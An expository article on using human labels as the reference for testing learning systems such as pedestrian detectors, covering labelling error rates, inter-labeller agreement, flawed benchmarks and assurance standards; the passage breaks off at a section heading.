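# Human labelling and supervision as validation of learning systems, and their limits in real-time decisions

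## What it means to validate a learning system with human labels

A learning system is a computer program that takes its behaviour from examples. In supervised learning, the form most common in safety-critical work, people collect sample inputs, such as photographs or X-ray images, and record what the output should be for each. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs mostly match the recorded ones. Each recorded output is a reference label, which engineers often call "ground truth", though it can be wrong. A labeller is anyone who chooses or checks these labels, whether a specialist such as a radiologist or someone with no special training.

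Engineers also use labels to judge the finished program. They set aside some labelled inputs, run the program on them and count how often its output agrees with the label. The argument that a learning system is fit for use relies heavily on these counts, whereas for other software it relies on a written requirement. This difference explains most of what is unusual about testing with labels.

### Testing with and without a written requirement

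A tester checking a program that should square its input enters 7, gets 49 and passes the program because the output meets that requirement. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues use the term "test oracle" for any procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour in this way. They define an oracle as a partial function that takes a sequence of inputs and observed responses and returns true, false or, for some sequences, nothing. They measure real oracles against an ideal one, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. For squaring, the requirement is as good as the ground truth, but Barr and colleagues concede that nobody can know the ground truth except in the most trivial cases.

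Safety-critical industries have built their methods on precise requirements, such as the requirement that a program return the square of its input. In civil aviation, as Goodloe of NASA explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, engineers refine a requirement until they have a precise condition φ that must be true when the system finishes, provided the conditions ψ were true when it started. Goodloe calls this an actionable specification, and a tester can deduce from it what counts as misbehaviour. Coverage rules then show how thoroughly the tests have exercised the code. For the most critical airborne software, every decision in the program, and every condition inside a decision, has to take each of its possible outcomes during testing.

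Suppose the requirement is "return true if there is a pedestrian in this image". Any driver understands it, but φ would have to be a condition on the values of several hundred thousand pixels, and nobody knows how to write one. Defining a pedestrian as an upright shape with two legs would exclude a woman in a long coat and a man whose legs are behind a parked van, and it would include some statues. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) raises the same difficulty about cars in images, as does Goodloe about hummingbirds. A coverage rule could require test images that activate every artificial neuron in a network, but Goodloe points out that this is easy to achieve and means little.

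The oracle problem in software testing is how to tell whether a system's output for a given input is right. Barr and colleagues write in their survey that when there is no specification, nor any partial substitute for one, the final source of an answer is a human being, and that the effort this requires is a research problem in its own right. By contrast, testing a pedestrian detector starts with a person's labels, which the automatic part of the test then looks up.

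### Data in place of a specification

If nobody can write down the requirement for a learning system, the training examples have to serve as the requirement. According to the National Academies, a learning component has a set of training examples where other components have a written functional specification. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, quote the slogan "data is the new specification". Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, describe data as encoding the requirements that the finished model should embody.

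A specification made of examples always has gaps, since nobody can photograph every street in every light. The National Academies explain that safety between the examples depends on an assumption of smoothness, which means that an input that lies between two training images should get a response that lies between their labels. They use the idea informally and add that some learning algorithms have trouble with it. The gaps are also hard to see. A reviewer may well notice that two pages of requirements leave out people lying on the road, but could leaf through 100,000 photographs without noticing that none of them shows such a person. This problem is worst for rare events. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a method from the University of York, hold that rare and dangerous events call for concrete requirements,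 though they grant that developers find it appealing to leave requirements implicit in the data.

Some things about a detector do go into writing. Bensalem and colleagues note that for object detection the performance requirement is fairly simple to state, usually as a ceiling on the error rate. The part that no engineer can write down is what counts as an error. Their definition of the failure rate shows where the gap lies:

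$$G_N=\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\{N(x)\neq f(x)\}\times O_p(x)$$

Here N(x) is the network's output for input x, and f(x) is the true output. **1**{…} equals 1 when N(x) and f(x) differ and 0 when they agree. O_p(x) is the operational profile, the probability that input x turns up in real use. For a given profile, the sum is the probability of a wrong output on one decision drawn from real use. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 uses this measure for failure on a random demand.

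Suppose that 90 per cent of a detector's frames are taken in daylight, with an error rate of 0.1 per cent; 9 per cent at dusk, with an error rate of 1 per cent; and 1 per cent at night, with an error rate of 20 per cent. The overall error rate is 0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.002 = 0.0038, or 38 wrong outputs in 10,000 frames. Night frames account for more than half of these errors, although they make up only 1 per cent of the total.

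A labelled test uses recorded labels in place of f, which nobody has, and a sample of images in place of O_p, which can only be estimated. Where two people label the same image differently, f has no single value for that image, and Bensalem and colleagues treat the resulting error as one that training cannot remove.

### One image, from camera to test result

Take a camera-based pedestrian detector in a car. It examines 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and for each one it has to decide whether there is a pedestrian and where. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built an emergency braking system around a detector with this frame rate and published the complete argument for its safety. Their system, SMIRK, exists only in a driving simulator. Its radar watches for objects less than four seconds from collision, and a camera frame then goes to a neural network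 that looks for a pedestrian. (A detector that judges every frame, radar or no radar, is simpler to reason about, and the figure of 36,000 decisions an hour assumes one.)

SMIRK's frames come from a simulator and measure 752 by 480 pixels. For photographs of a real street, a person would draw a box around each object and assign it a class. In SMIRK, the simulator marks the pedestrian's pixels exactly, and a script turns the marked area into a box. The label is one row in a text file, giving the class number followed by the box's centre, width and height as fractions of the image. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 120 tall in the middle of the frame becomes "0 0.5 0.5 0.053 0.25". Under the data requirements, the box must contain the whole pedestrian and be no more than 10 per cent larger, in either dimension, than the smallest box that does.

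The network receives the frame without the label and returns a box with a confidence score. Borg and colleagues accept the box if its confidence reaches 0.448, a threshold they chose to keep false positives to about one per 1,000 images in their development data. The test program then divides the area the two boxes share by the area they cover together to get an overlap score. Suppose the network's box has the right size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right. The shared area is 30 × 120 = 3,600 pixels and the combined area is 6,000, so the overlap score is 0.6. At 20 pixels too far, it falls to 0.33. The team had set the pass mark at 0.5, so the first box is a true positive and the second is a false positive. If the network returns no box for a frame that has a label, it has missed a pedestrian, and the result is a false negative.

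Borg and colleagues show two "false positives", with scores of 0.3 and 0.4, in which the network had found a real pedestrian but drawn the box too small or too large. If that pedestrian had been on a collision course, braking would have been right both times. In one of the two cases they doubt the reference box itself, which probably stretches downwards to include a single stray pixel. The test therefore counts disagreements with a label beyond a tolerance that the team chose after discussion. Borg and colleagues conclude that tests of the whole system are needed to find out how those disagreements relate to collisions. In those tests the oracle problem mostly goes away, because the simulator shows whether the car would hit the pedestrian if it did not brake.

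It goes away because somebody placed the pedestrian in the scene. A simulator is one of the few settings where testers come close to having f. The drawback concerns O_p. The National Academies list the step from simulated to real inputs as a cause of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs engineers trained or tested a system on and those it receives in use. SMIRK's simulated world has eight pedestrian figures, and the only child is a boy. So the project is a good example of how testers get from labels to a verdict, but it offers no evidence on how well people label real streets.

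### Three jobs for the expert

"Human labelling" and "human oversight" cover three different jobs. An expert may supply labels that the network learns from, supply labels that testers compare with its outputs, or provide live supervision, which means watching or approving decisions while there is still time to change them.

Wrong training labels make the network worse, but a good test can still expose the harm. If the test labels are wrong, the network is unchanged but its measured performance is unreliable, and later laboratory work may not reveal the error. The worst case is the same mistake in both sets of labels. If the labelling instructions lead everyone to leave out people in wheelchairs, the network learns to ignore them and scores better on the test for doing so. This is a strong reason to follow the National Academies' advice that a separate team write its own data requirements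 for testing and collect its own data. The National Academies also suggest having several teams draft the requirements independently and treating good agreement between the drafts as a sign that the requirements are valid.

Live supervision needs no stored labels. The supervisor judges each case as it arises, and a good intervention prevents the harm regardless of the system's failure rate. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to consider the supervisor when deciding how much safety the learning component itself must provide, and to allow for automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output. One of their examples is a six-month hospital trial in which a system for diagnosing retinal disease offers guidance and clinicians make every decision.

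How much the supervisor can help depends on how the system fails. Borg and colleagues rated the driver's control over two hazards for SMIRK. They rated it as high when the system misses a pedestrian, because the driver can still brake. If the system brakes hard for a pedestrian who is not there, the driver has no chance to counteract the braking, so they rated control as very low.

### Verification, validation and the "validation set"

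Engineers verify a finished system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that it is fit for its intended use. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that SMIRK follows, makes a related distinction between testing against known hazardous situations (verification) and searching for unknown ones (validation).

Machine-learning practice adds a third, confusing usage. Ashmore and colleagues warn that "model validation" in this field means the frequent checks developers run during training to tune the learning procedure. SMIRK's developers set aside about a fifth of their development data as a validation set in this sense, and used its 27,843 images to choose the confidence threshold. Good results on those images do not validate the system in the engineer's sense, because the developers had already tuned it to them.

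If the labels are the specification, the comparison of boxes described above is verification, because it checks the network's output against the recorded answers. Validation also requires an argument that those answers are the right ones for driving on real roads and that the test images represent those roads. This argument matters as much as the score, because a detector can match every label and still be unfit for use if the labels describe the wrong task.

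### The five assumptions

The formula for the failure rate shows what the argument has to contain. A labelled test replaces f with labels and O_p with a finite sample, and then carries the result forward to a system in use. Each replacement needs an assumption:

1. The labels are right, so that agreement with a label means agreement with f.
2. The test cases resemble real use, so that the sample can stand in for O_p.
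3. There are enough of them for a low count of errors to indicate a low failure rate.
4. The test data are independent of training, so that the score reflects performance on new inputs and not memory of old ones.
5. The system and its surroundings stay as they were in the test, so that the N, f and O_p of next year's traffic are still the ones behind the measurement.

Validation depends on all of these assumptions, and extra strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. A million test frames easily satisfy the third assumption, but they do not help if the labellers skipped every wheelchair user.

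### Where labelled data enter an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hawkins and colleagues use the older term "safety case". In AMLAS, building one for a learning component takes six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. Labelled data enter at the data management stage.

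There the developers write requirements for the data under the headings of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Accuracy covers the first assumption. The team should set its labelling rules in advance, including details such as recording a pedestrian's position at the point nearest the roadway. It can offer evidence that the labels are right through an analysis of the labelling process (for example, showing that at least three people agreed on each label) or an expert's check of a random subset.

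Relevance and completeness bear on the second assumption, and complete coverage is usually impossible. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations for a classifier of 43 road signs, given seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. They expect most practical systems to leave some combinations out, and ask developers to explain why the omissions are harmless.

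The same stage produces three labelled data sets. Developers train the network on the development data and compare candidate versions of it on the internal test data. People sufficiently independent of the developers use the verification data at stage five, and the developers never see these data. Hawkins and colleagues give a reason for this that is specific to learning. If developers know which image caused a failure, they can find a model that handles that image but still fails on others of its kind.

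SMIRK is an example of this independence in practice. One company led the development, engineers from another ran the verification, and no simulated pedestrian appears in more than one of the three sets. This separation helps, but all three sets come from one simulator and one family of scripts, so a gap in the scripts would affect them all. The later whole-system tests also reuse a pedestrian from the development set.

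The second assumption is in some tension with another piece of York's advice. Hawkins and colleagues want verification data to push the model to its breaking point, with a particular focus on difficult conditions. This is a sensible way to find faults but a misleading way to estimate the failure rate, because foggy nights are far rarer in real driving than in such a data set. Testers can do both if they measure the error rate separately in each scenario, as the National Academies recommend, and then weight the results by how often each scenario occurs. This is the same calculation as in the daylight, dusk and night example, and its accuracy depends on how well testers know the weights.

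Evidence for the fifth assumption comes last, and there is probably less of it than for the others. Under AMLAS, developers test the whole system at deployment, record the conditions their evidence depends on, and build in checks on those conditions. For example, if the evidence for a car's detector covers only daylight, the car should measure the light and hand control back to a human driver when it gets too dark. A complete case would also have to show that the system keeps meeting its requirements in operation. AMLAS includes that claim in its outline but refers readers elsewhere for the argument. The National Academies add that some of the assumptions cannot be checked before deployment, in particular the assumption that the training data already vary in every important way that novel inputs will.

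All of this takes a lot of work. SMIRK handles at most one upright pedestrian, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h and with no other traffic, yet the safety case for its learning component has 34 artefacts.

### When no person is present

Every label in such a case belongs to a past input, so the frame the detector is processing now has no label. If the car had a dependable source of the right answer for the current frame, it would use that source instead of the detector. An attentive driver provides at least a slow human oracle for the live scene. Without a driver, the car faces the full oracle problem with every new frame, ten times a second.

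The failure rate measured in the laboratory describes a population of decisions. A rate of 0.0038 means that, on average, about 137 of the 36,000 outputs in an hour will be wrong, but we cannot tell from the rate which ones.

Goodloe distinguishes between what a machine can and cannot check while it runs. If an autopilot must stay inside a fixed boundary, a simple program can compare its position with that boundary at every moment, because the rule is an actionable specification. No comparable program can confirm that a classifier was right to report a bluebird. Designers can instead add a runtime monitor, which automatically checks a related property that they know how to specify. SMIRK has two such monitors. One measures how closely the frame resembles the training images, and the other applies rules of thumb, such as that pedestrians do not fly. Either can give grounds for rejecting a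 detection, but a frame can pass both with no pedestrian in it.

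## How experts fix the correct output, and how often they are wrong

Anyone who tests a system against labels assumes that the labels are right. To justify this, a careful team writes a guideline, has several people label each image independently, measures how far they agree, settles the disagreements and audits a sample of the result. Errors get in at every stage, and in published data sets they are common enough to obscure the failure rate of a good detector.

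### From guideline to reference label

The labelling guideline for a pedestrian detector has to define who counts as a pedestrian, which can be hard to decide. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 people at companies and research institutes that work on automated driving, and sorted the labelling errors the interviewees described into 18 types. One interviewee recalled doubts over whether a pedestrian on a scooter was relevant. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper about the guidelines, gives construction workers as another doubtful case. Another interviewee had worked with a list of object classes from the United States that did not include trams.

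The guideline also has to specify where the box goes. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had people relabel the pedestrians in KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car. When a person was partly hidden, some labellers boxed only the visible part and others estimated where the whole body was. Either rule can work, but a team has to pick one. If a parked car hides the lower 60 per cent of a man, the box around the visible part covers 40 per cent of the box around his whole body. The overlap score is 0.4, so a detector trained on one rule would miss a pass mark of 0.5 on labels made under the other, even if it had clearly detected him.

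Making the guideline longer may not help. A perception expert at a labelling company told Saeeda and colleagues that labellers should not have to read 140 pages, and a data scientist pointed out that no guideline can be both concise and complete. Teams therefore tend to revise the rules as odd cases turn up. They then have to correct the labels made under the old rules, or the data set will contain inconsistent definitions of classes such as "pedestrian".

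Next, two or more people label each image without seeing one another's answers, because people tend to accept an answer that is already on the screen. One interviewee, a researcher, described labellers who trusted automatic tools so much that they approved the tools' suggestions without checking them. Such tools are now routine. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes large pipelines in which one neural network draws the labels and another looks for its mistakes. This saves a lot of labour, but some of the remaining errors are a neural network's, and a detector under test probably shares more of those than of the errors a tired person makes.

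After measuring agreement, the team has to settle the disputed cases, either by asking a senior labeller to decide or by collecting more votes. Penquitt and colleagues collected 11 more answers to each question on which the first 11 were badly split. Asking a senior labeller is quicker but may only add another interpretation of the guideline. A quality expert in the companion study said that supervisors sometimes change a label because they interpret the scene differently.

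Finally, experts audit a random sample of the finished labels. Penquitt and colleagues checked 200 of their relabelled images and found 377 pedestrians with a box, two without one, and three boxes that were probably duplicates. Many commercial teams can't afford this much checking. Saeeda and colleagues heard of one case where halving the rate of manual review let misclassifications through in the unchecked data. A data scientist at a supplier of safety software estimated that fixing such budget-driven errors costs three times as much as labelling properly at the start. These are individual recollections, so they are better evidence of where checking fails than of how often it fails.

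### How much agreement is more than luck

The obvious measure of agreement is the share of images on which two labellers give the same answer. It misleads when pedestrians are rare, because two people who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

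P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if each labeller kept the same proportion of yes and no answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two labellers each mark 5 per cent of 1,000 images as containing a pedestrian, and they agree on 95 per cent of the images. By chance they would both say "no" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 per cent of the images and both say "yes" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent, so the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is 90.5 per cent. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47.

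The result is much worse than 95 per cent agreement suggests because the labellers often disagreed about which images contained pedestrians. Each marked 50 images, but only 25 of these were the same, and the 25 that each marked alone make up the 50 disagreements. When one labeller saw a pedestrian, the other agreed only half the time. To reach a kappa of 0.8 at this frequency, they would have to agree on 98.1 per cent of the images. If half the images had pedestrians in them, 95 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.9.

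Kappa measures how much labellers agree beyond chance, not whether their labels are right. If the guideline leads both labellers to skip people in wheelchairs, they will agree on every one of those images and kappa will go up.

### Combining several answers

When three people label each image, the simplest rule is to go with the majority. If each is wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

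$$3\times0.05^2\times0.95+0.05^3=0.00725$$

If three labellers are each wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.7 per cent of the time, a sevenfold improvement. If all three make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the two extra labellers add cost without improving accuracy.

Real teams are somewhere in between. Suppose a flaw in the guideline makes every labeller wrong on 1 per cent of the images, and independent errors bring each labeller's total error rate to 5 per cent. The majority is then wrong about 1.5 per cent of the time. Adding labellers would reduce the roughly 0.5 per cent that comes from independent errors, but could not bring the total below 1 per cent.

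A majority vote also gives a careless labeller as much weight as a careful one. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method of estimating each labeller's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. It starts with a provisional answer for each image, such as the majority's. It then counts how often each labeller disagrees with those answers, counting missed pedestrians separately from false sightings. It uses these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for each image, giving more weight to labellers who seem reliable. It then re-estimates the error rates from the new probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

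This method can estimate error rates without an answer key, as a simplified version shows. Each of three labellers has one error rate e, the same for both kinds of mistake, and r stands for 1 − 2e. Two labellers with independent errors agree with probability (1 + r₁r₂) / 2. Suppose the three pairs agree on 93.2, 88.4 and 86.0 per cent of the images. The products of their r values are then 0.864, 0.768 and 0.72. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives r₁² = 0.9216. So r₁ is 0.96, and the first labeller is wrong 2 per cent of the time. The same steps give error rates of 5 and 10 per cent for the second and third labellers.

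The algebra depends on the labellers' errors being independent once the true answer is fixed. If two labellers share a blind spot and both fail to mark a man in a wheelchair, the method counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy. It then gives a higher estimated error rate to the third labeller, who marked him correctly.

### Measured error in published data sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), was the first broad measurement of label errors. They examined ten popular collections of images, text and audio, using a trained classifier to flag items whose recorded label looked improbable. They then showed flagged items, with the recorded label and the classifier's alternative, to five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three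 of the five workers upheld it, and about half of the flagged labels were errors by this standard.

The share of wrong labels averaged at least 3.3 per cent across the datasets, ranging from 0.15 per cent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10 per cent for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. It was nearly 6 per cent for ImageNet, for years the standard collection for image classification. These figures are lower bounds, because nobody rechecked the labels that the classifier did not flag.

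In those image sets, the labeller only had to name what was in a picture. A pedestrian labeller has to search a whole street scene, with nothing to mark a person who has been missed, and people are also worse at spotting things that rarely appear. The KITTI study suggests that searching is a good deal harder. Penquitt and colleagues had people search for every human figure in 1,497 images, using two methods. Eleven people then judged whether each boxed figure was a real human, and 11 judged what the person was doing. The original data had 896 pedestrian boxes for these images. Penquitt and colleagues estimated that between 18 and 49 per cent of pedestrians were missing or badly boxed, depending on what they counted.

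The lower figure is fairer to KITTI's labellers. It leaves out anything less than 25 pixels tall or in regions that KITTI marks as "don't care", and it counts only cases that scored at least 0.8 on the new labellers' combined estimate of whether they were pedestrians. That leaves 206 errors. In 109 of them, the original had a box nearby, but it overlapped the new one by less than half, which is partly a matter of drawing style. The other 97 pedestrians had no box at all, and 42 of those were at least 40 pixels tall. Missing 97 people against 896 labelled ones is a lot for a data set used to train and test pedestrian detectors. The relabelling also found 85 original boxes with no pedestrian in them.

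Software can help find some of these errors. Most tools run a trained detector over the images and look for places where it draws a box and the data set has none. They rank these places by how likely a label error seems, and people check the top of the list. In KITTI, with the regions marked "don't care" included, there were 330 errors to find. One detector, YOLOX, proposed boxes for 186 of them, missing 44 per cent, while another, Cascade R-CNN, missed 21 per cent. When smaller and more doubtful figures were also counted, the share of errors missed rose to as much as 66 per cent. The main limit is the detector, since both of these had been trained on data with few small pedestrians and seldom proposed boxes for them.

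In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged good labels by deleting objects, changing their class or inventing new ones, then trained a network to spot the damage. They released 459 real label errors from Cityscapes, another street data set. As with Northcutt's figures, this count is a minimum and does not give an error rate.

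### What a good label costs

The KITTI project also provides rare data on how long labelling takes. Penquitt and colleagues timed the labellers and compared several ways of deciding whether a box contained a pedestrian. The times below are totals for everyone who answered, so the 38 seconds in the first row is about 3.4 seconds for each of 11 people. The last column gives the average width of the 95 per cent confidence interval around the estimated probability that the box contains a pedestrian.

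| Method | Answers per box | Labour per box | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it a pedestrian?" | 11 | 38 s | 0.41 |
| "Is it a real human?" and "What is the activity?" | 22 | 57 s | 0.29 |
| The same two questions, with extra answers for disputed boxes | 33 | 78 s | 0.26 |
| Full procedure, with duplicate boxes pooled | 48 | 125 s | 0.24 |

In the cheapest method, eleven people answered the single yes-or-no question for every box. This relabelling introduced several hundred new errors, and Penquitt and colleagues conclude that low-quality relabelling creates more errors than it removes. Splitting the question into two simpler ones and asking more people made the answers more stable.

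The full procedure's combined search, in which labellers draw the boxes, took another 104 seconds a box. This brings the total to 229 seconds, not counting the manual removal of duplicates. At the €4.50 an hour that the labellers earned, a box costs about 29 cents in wages, but a test of realistic size would be expensive. If each of the 36,000 frames in an hour of driving showed one pedestrian, labelling them all to this standard would take nearly 2,300 hours.

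### Expert answers to hard questions

Two recent corrections of well-known AI tests suggest that even experts with enough time make errors like these, not just hurried workers on low pay.

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, written and vetted by expert mathematicians, that typically take a specialist hours to solve. In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation behind it, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, the corrected edition addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the new edition showed a significant increase in AI mathematical ability, as one would expect if faulty reference answers had caused correct solutions to be marked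 wrong.

SWE-bench Verified is a more worrying case, because experts had already checked it thoroughly. In each problem, a program has to repair a fault in real software, and automatic tests check whether the repair works. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 candidate problems, three to each problem, and kept the best 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of those 500, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138.

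In most of the flawed problems, the tests were too narrow. One test fails any repair that does not include a function called get_annotation, a name the problem description never mentions. In other problems, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description did not require. The 59.4 per cent applies to a selection of hard cases, so it is not the error rate for the whole set. If every problem outside the audit was sound, about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 per cent, were flawed.

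OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too. OpenAI also pointed to GDPval, where professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers judge each solution as a whole. This avoids brittle tests, but the verdict then depends on the judgement of reviewers, who can disagree just as labellers do.

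The three independent reviews of each problem in 2024 were a reasonable precaution. They failed, probably because the reviewers had to read the tests and imagine which correct solutions would fail them, which is much harder than studying solutions that have actually failed. An expert who knows one right answer well may also be especially unlikely to think of another.

### What label errors do to a test

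Take a yes-or-no task, such as whether there is a pedestrian in the frame. Let p be the system's error rate and e the error rate of the labels, and suppose the two sets of errors are independent. The system and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is

$$d=p(1-e)+e(1-p)=p+e-2pe$$

With a system error of 0.1 per cent and Northcutt's average label error of 3.3 per cent, the disagreement rate d is 3.4 per cent. That average comes from other tasks, so it is only a plausible figure here. In a million frames, the system and the labels would disagree on about 33,900. The system would be wrong in 967 of those and the label in the other 33,000 or so.

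Good and bad systems get almost the same result on this test. If the system were ten times worse, with an error rate of 1 per cent, d would rise only to 4.2 per cent. If it were ten times better, d would fall to 3.3 per cent. To solve for p, testers would need to know e very precisely. If they know only that e lies between 3.2 and 3.4 per cent, an observed d of 3.4 per cent is compatible with any system error rate from zero to about 0.2 per cent.

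At least independent label errors make the system look worse than it is, so they err on the side of caution. Shared errors do the opposite. Let s be the probability that the system and the label are both wrong on the same frame. On a yes-or-no task, two wrong answers are the same answer, so the test counts them as a success, and the formula becomes

$$d=p+e-2s$$

If the errors are independent, s equals pe, which is tiny. But a system that has learned its labellers' habits will be wrong where they are wrong. In the extreme case, it copies all their errors and makes no others. Then p, e and s are all 3.3 per cent, d is zero, and the system gets a perfect score even though it is wrong on about one frame in 30.

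There is evidence that systems pick up such habits. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled ImageNet pictures, the large network NASNet matched the original, wrong labels more often than the small ResNet-18 did, and the corrected labels less often. Correcting the labels did not change the networks' ranking on the full test, because too few pictures were affected. But the team calculated that if the share of mislabelled pictures went up by 6 per cent, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. The KITTI detectors look like another case, since they rarely proposed small pedestrians after training on data with few of them.

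A natural response to label error is to recheck every case where the system and the label disagree, and to correct the label where the system was right. This takes little work, since disagreements are a small part of the test, but it makes the system's error rate look too low. Suppose that in a million frames the system is wrong on 10,000 and the labels on 33,000, and that 8,000 of these errors are shared. A perfect review of the 27,000 disagreements would find the system wrong in 2,000 cases and right in 25,000, so the measured error rate would drop from 2.7 to 0.2 per cent, although the true rate is 1 per cent. The review can only lower the measured rate, because it leaves out the frames where system and label agree, including the 8,000 where both are wrong.

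The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreements as well. In this example, the two agree on 973,000 frames and are both wrong on 8,000 of those, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about eight errors. (The section on failure rates covers how large the sample has to be.) Many label audits skip this step. OpenAI, for example, checked only problems its model had trouble with, so it could find tests that reject good repairs but was unlikely to find tests that accept bad ones.

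### When there is no single right answer

The formulas assume that every image has one correct label, but some apparent errors arise because the question has no single answer. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that failed Northcutt's check, the workers agreed on a clear replacement for 1,428, or about half. For 597 they judged that the original label and the alternative both applied, and for 293 that neither did. They reached no majority on the remaining 598.

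Some labelling problems come from the classes themselves. Liem and Panichella (2020), in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, ran four well-known networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For 4.5 per cent of the images, the official label was not in any network's top five predictions. They argue that when a label is consistently missing from several good models' predictions, the label may be at fault. They also found classes that are hard or impossible to tell apart, including "tub" and "bathtub", and "laptop" and "notebook". More careful labelling cannot solve this problem when two classes are names for the same thing.

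For pedestrians, Penquitt and colleagues recommend probabilistic labels, which record how the answers were split. They multiply the share of labellers who saw a real human by the share who said the person was walking, running or standing. If all 11 labellers saw a human but only six said the person was doing one of these, the score is 1 × 6/11, or 0.55. As a check, they asked three experts to sort 200 boxes into "clearly", "maybe" and "no". The "maybe" boxes averaged 0.48, close to the ideal 0.5.

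A majority vote would record that figure as a pedestrian and hide the fact that five people disagreed. If testers keep the score instead, they can require the detector to find everyone who scores above 0.8, and can report its performance on the doubtful cases separately. The choice of threshold strongly affects the count of label errors, which in KITTI falls from 384 to 206 when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and all other conditions stay the same. Probabilistic labels may also help in training. Penquitt and colleagues cite earlier work in which such labels improved detection accuracy and made a network's confidence scores more realistic.

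One objection is cost, since a probability based on 11 answers is still very uncertain, as the interval widths show. The other is that a score near 0.5 can arise for different reasons. Labellers may disagree about a man on a scooter because the guideline is vague, in which case the team should decide what it wants the car to do and rewrite the guideline. Or they may disagree about a dark shape at the roadside because the picture is too poor. Somebody either was or wasn't standing there, and a later frame or another sensor might show which. A label of 0.5 describes the labellers' doubt about the picture, but the car still has to brake or carry on.

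### What standards and law require

ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification on AI safety for road vehicles, treats a data set as something to engineer in its own right. Its data life cycle, as summarised by Abbaspour and colleagues, runs from requirements, design and implementation (including labelling) to verification, validation and maintenance. The specification lists nine properties that a data set should have, including accuracy, correctness, completeness and traceability. Developers must verify and validate the data set itself, and support both steps with objective evidence.

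"Accuracy" is hard to turn into a testable requirement. One example from Abbaspour and colleagues requires at least 10,000 images, all labelled, so a set of 11,000 fails if only 9,500 have labels. Another allows pedestrians who are up to 70 per cent hidden, so a sample marked 70.1 per cent fails. A script can check both requirements in seconds. They add that a sample marked 70.0 per cent should also fail if that figure is wrong, but a script cannot detect this, so somebody has to look at the image again. None of the examples limits how many labels may be wrong.

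Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to include annotation and labelling in their data governance. It also requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. That qualification means the Act sets no maximum error rate, but it is sensible given the figures above, because a strict ban on label errors would rule out practically every data set in use. The article would apply to a hospital system that ranks emergency patients, but it mostly doesn't apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle-approval rules.

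So developers have to justify a limit themselves, and the disagreement formula shows how strict it would need to be. To measure a system error of 0.1 per cent directly, the label error has to be well below 0.1 per cent, which is more than 30 times lower than Northcutt's average of 3.3 per cent. In theory, five labellers who are each wrong 3.3 per cent of the time would meet that limit if their errors were independent, because their majority would be wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But if a single bad rule in the guideline led them to mislabel one image in 1,000, the label error would be above the limit again, no matter how many people followed the rule.

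## What a labelled test can show about the failure rate

Even if every reference label is right, a test only estimates the failure rate, because it covers only a sample of the inputs that the system will receive in use. The failure rate, p, is the probability of a wrong output on one decision from the operational profile. Testers draw frames at random from the profile, compare the system's outputs with the labels, and infer p from the number of errors.

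### Tests without a single failure

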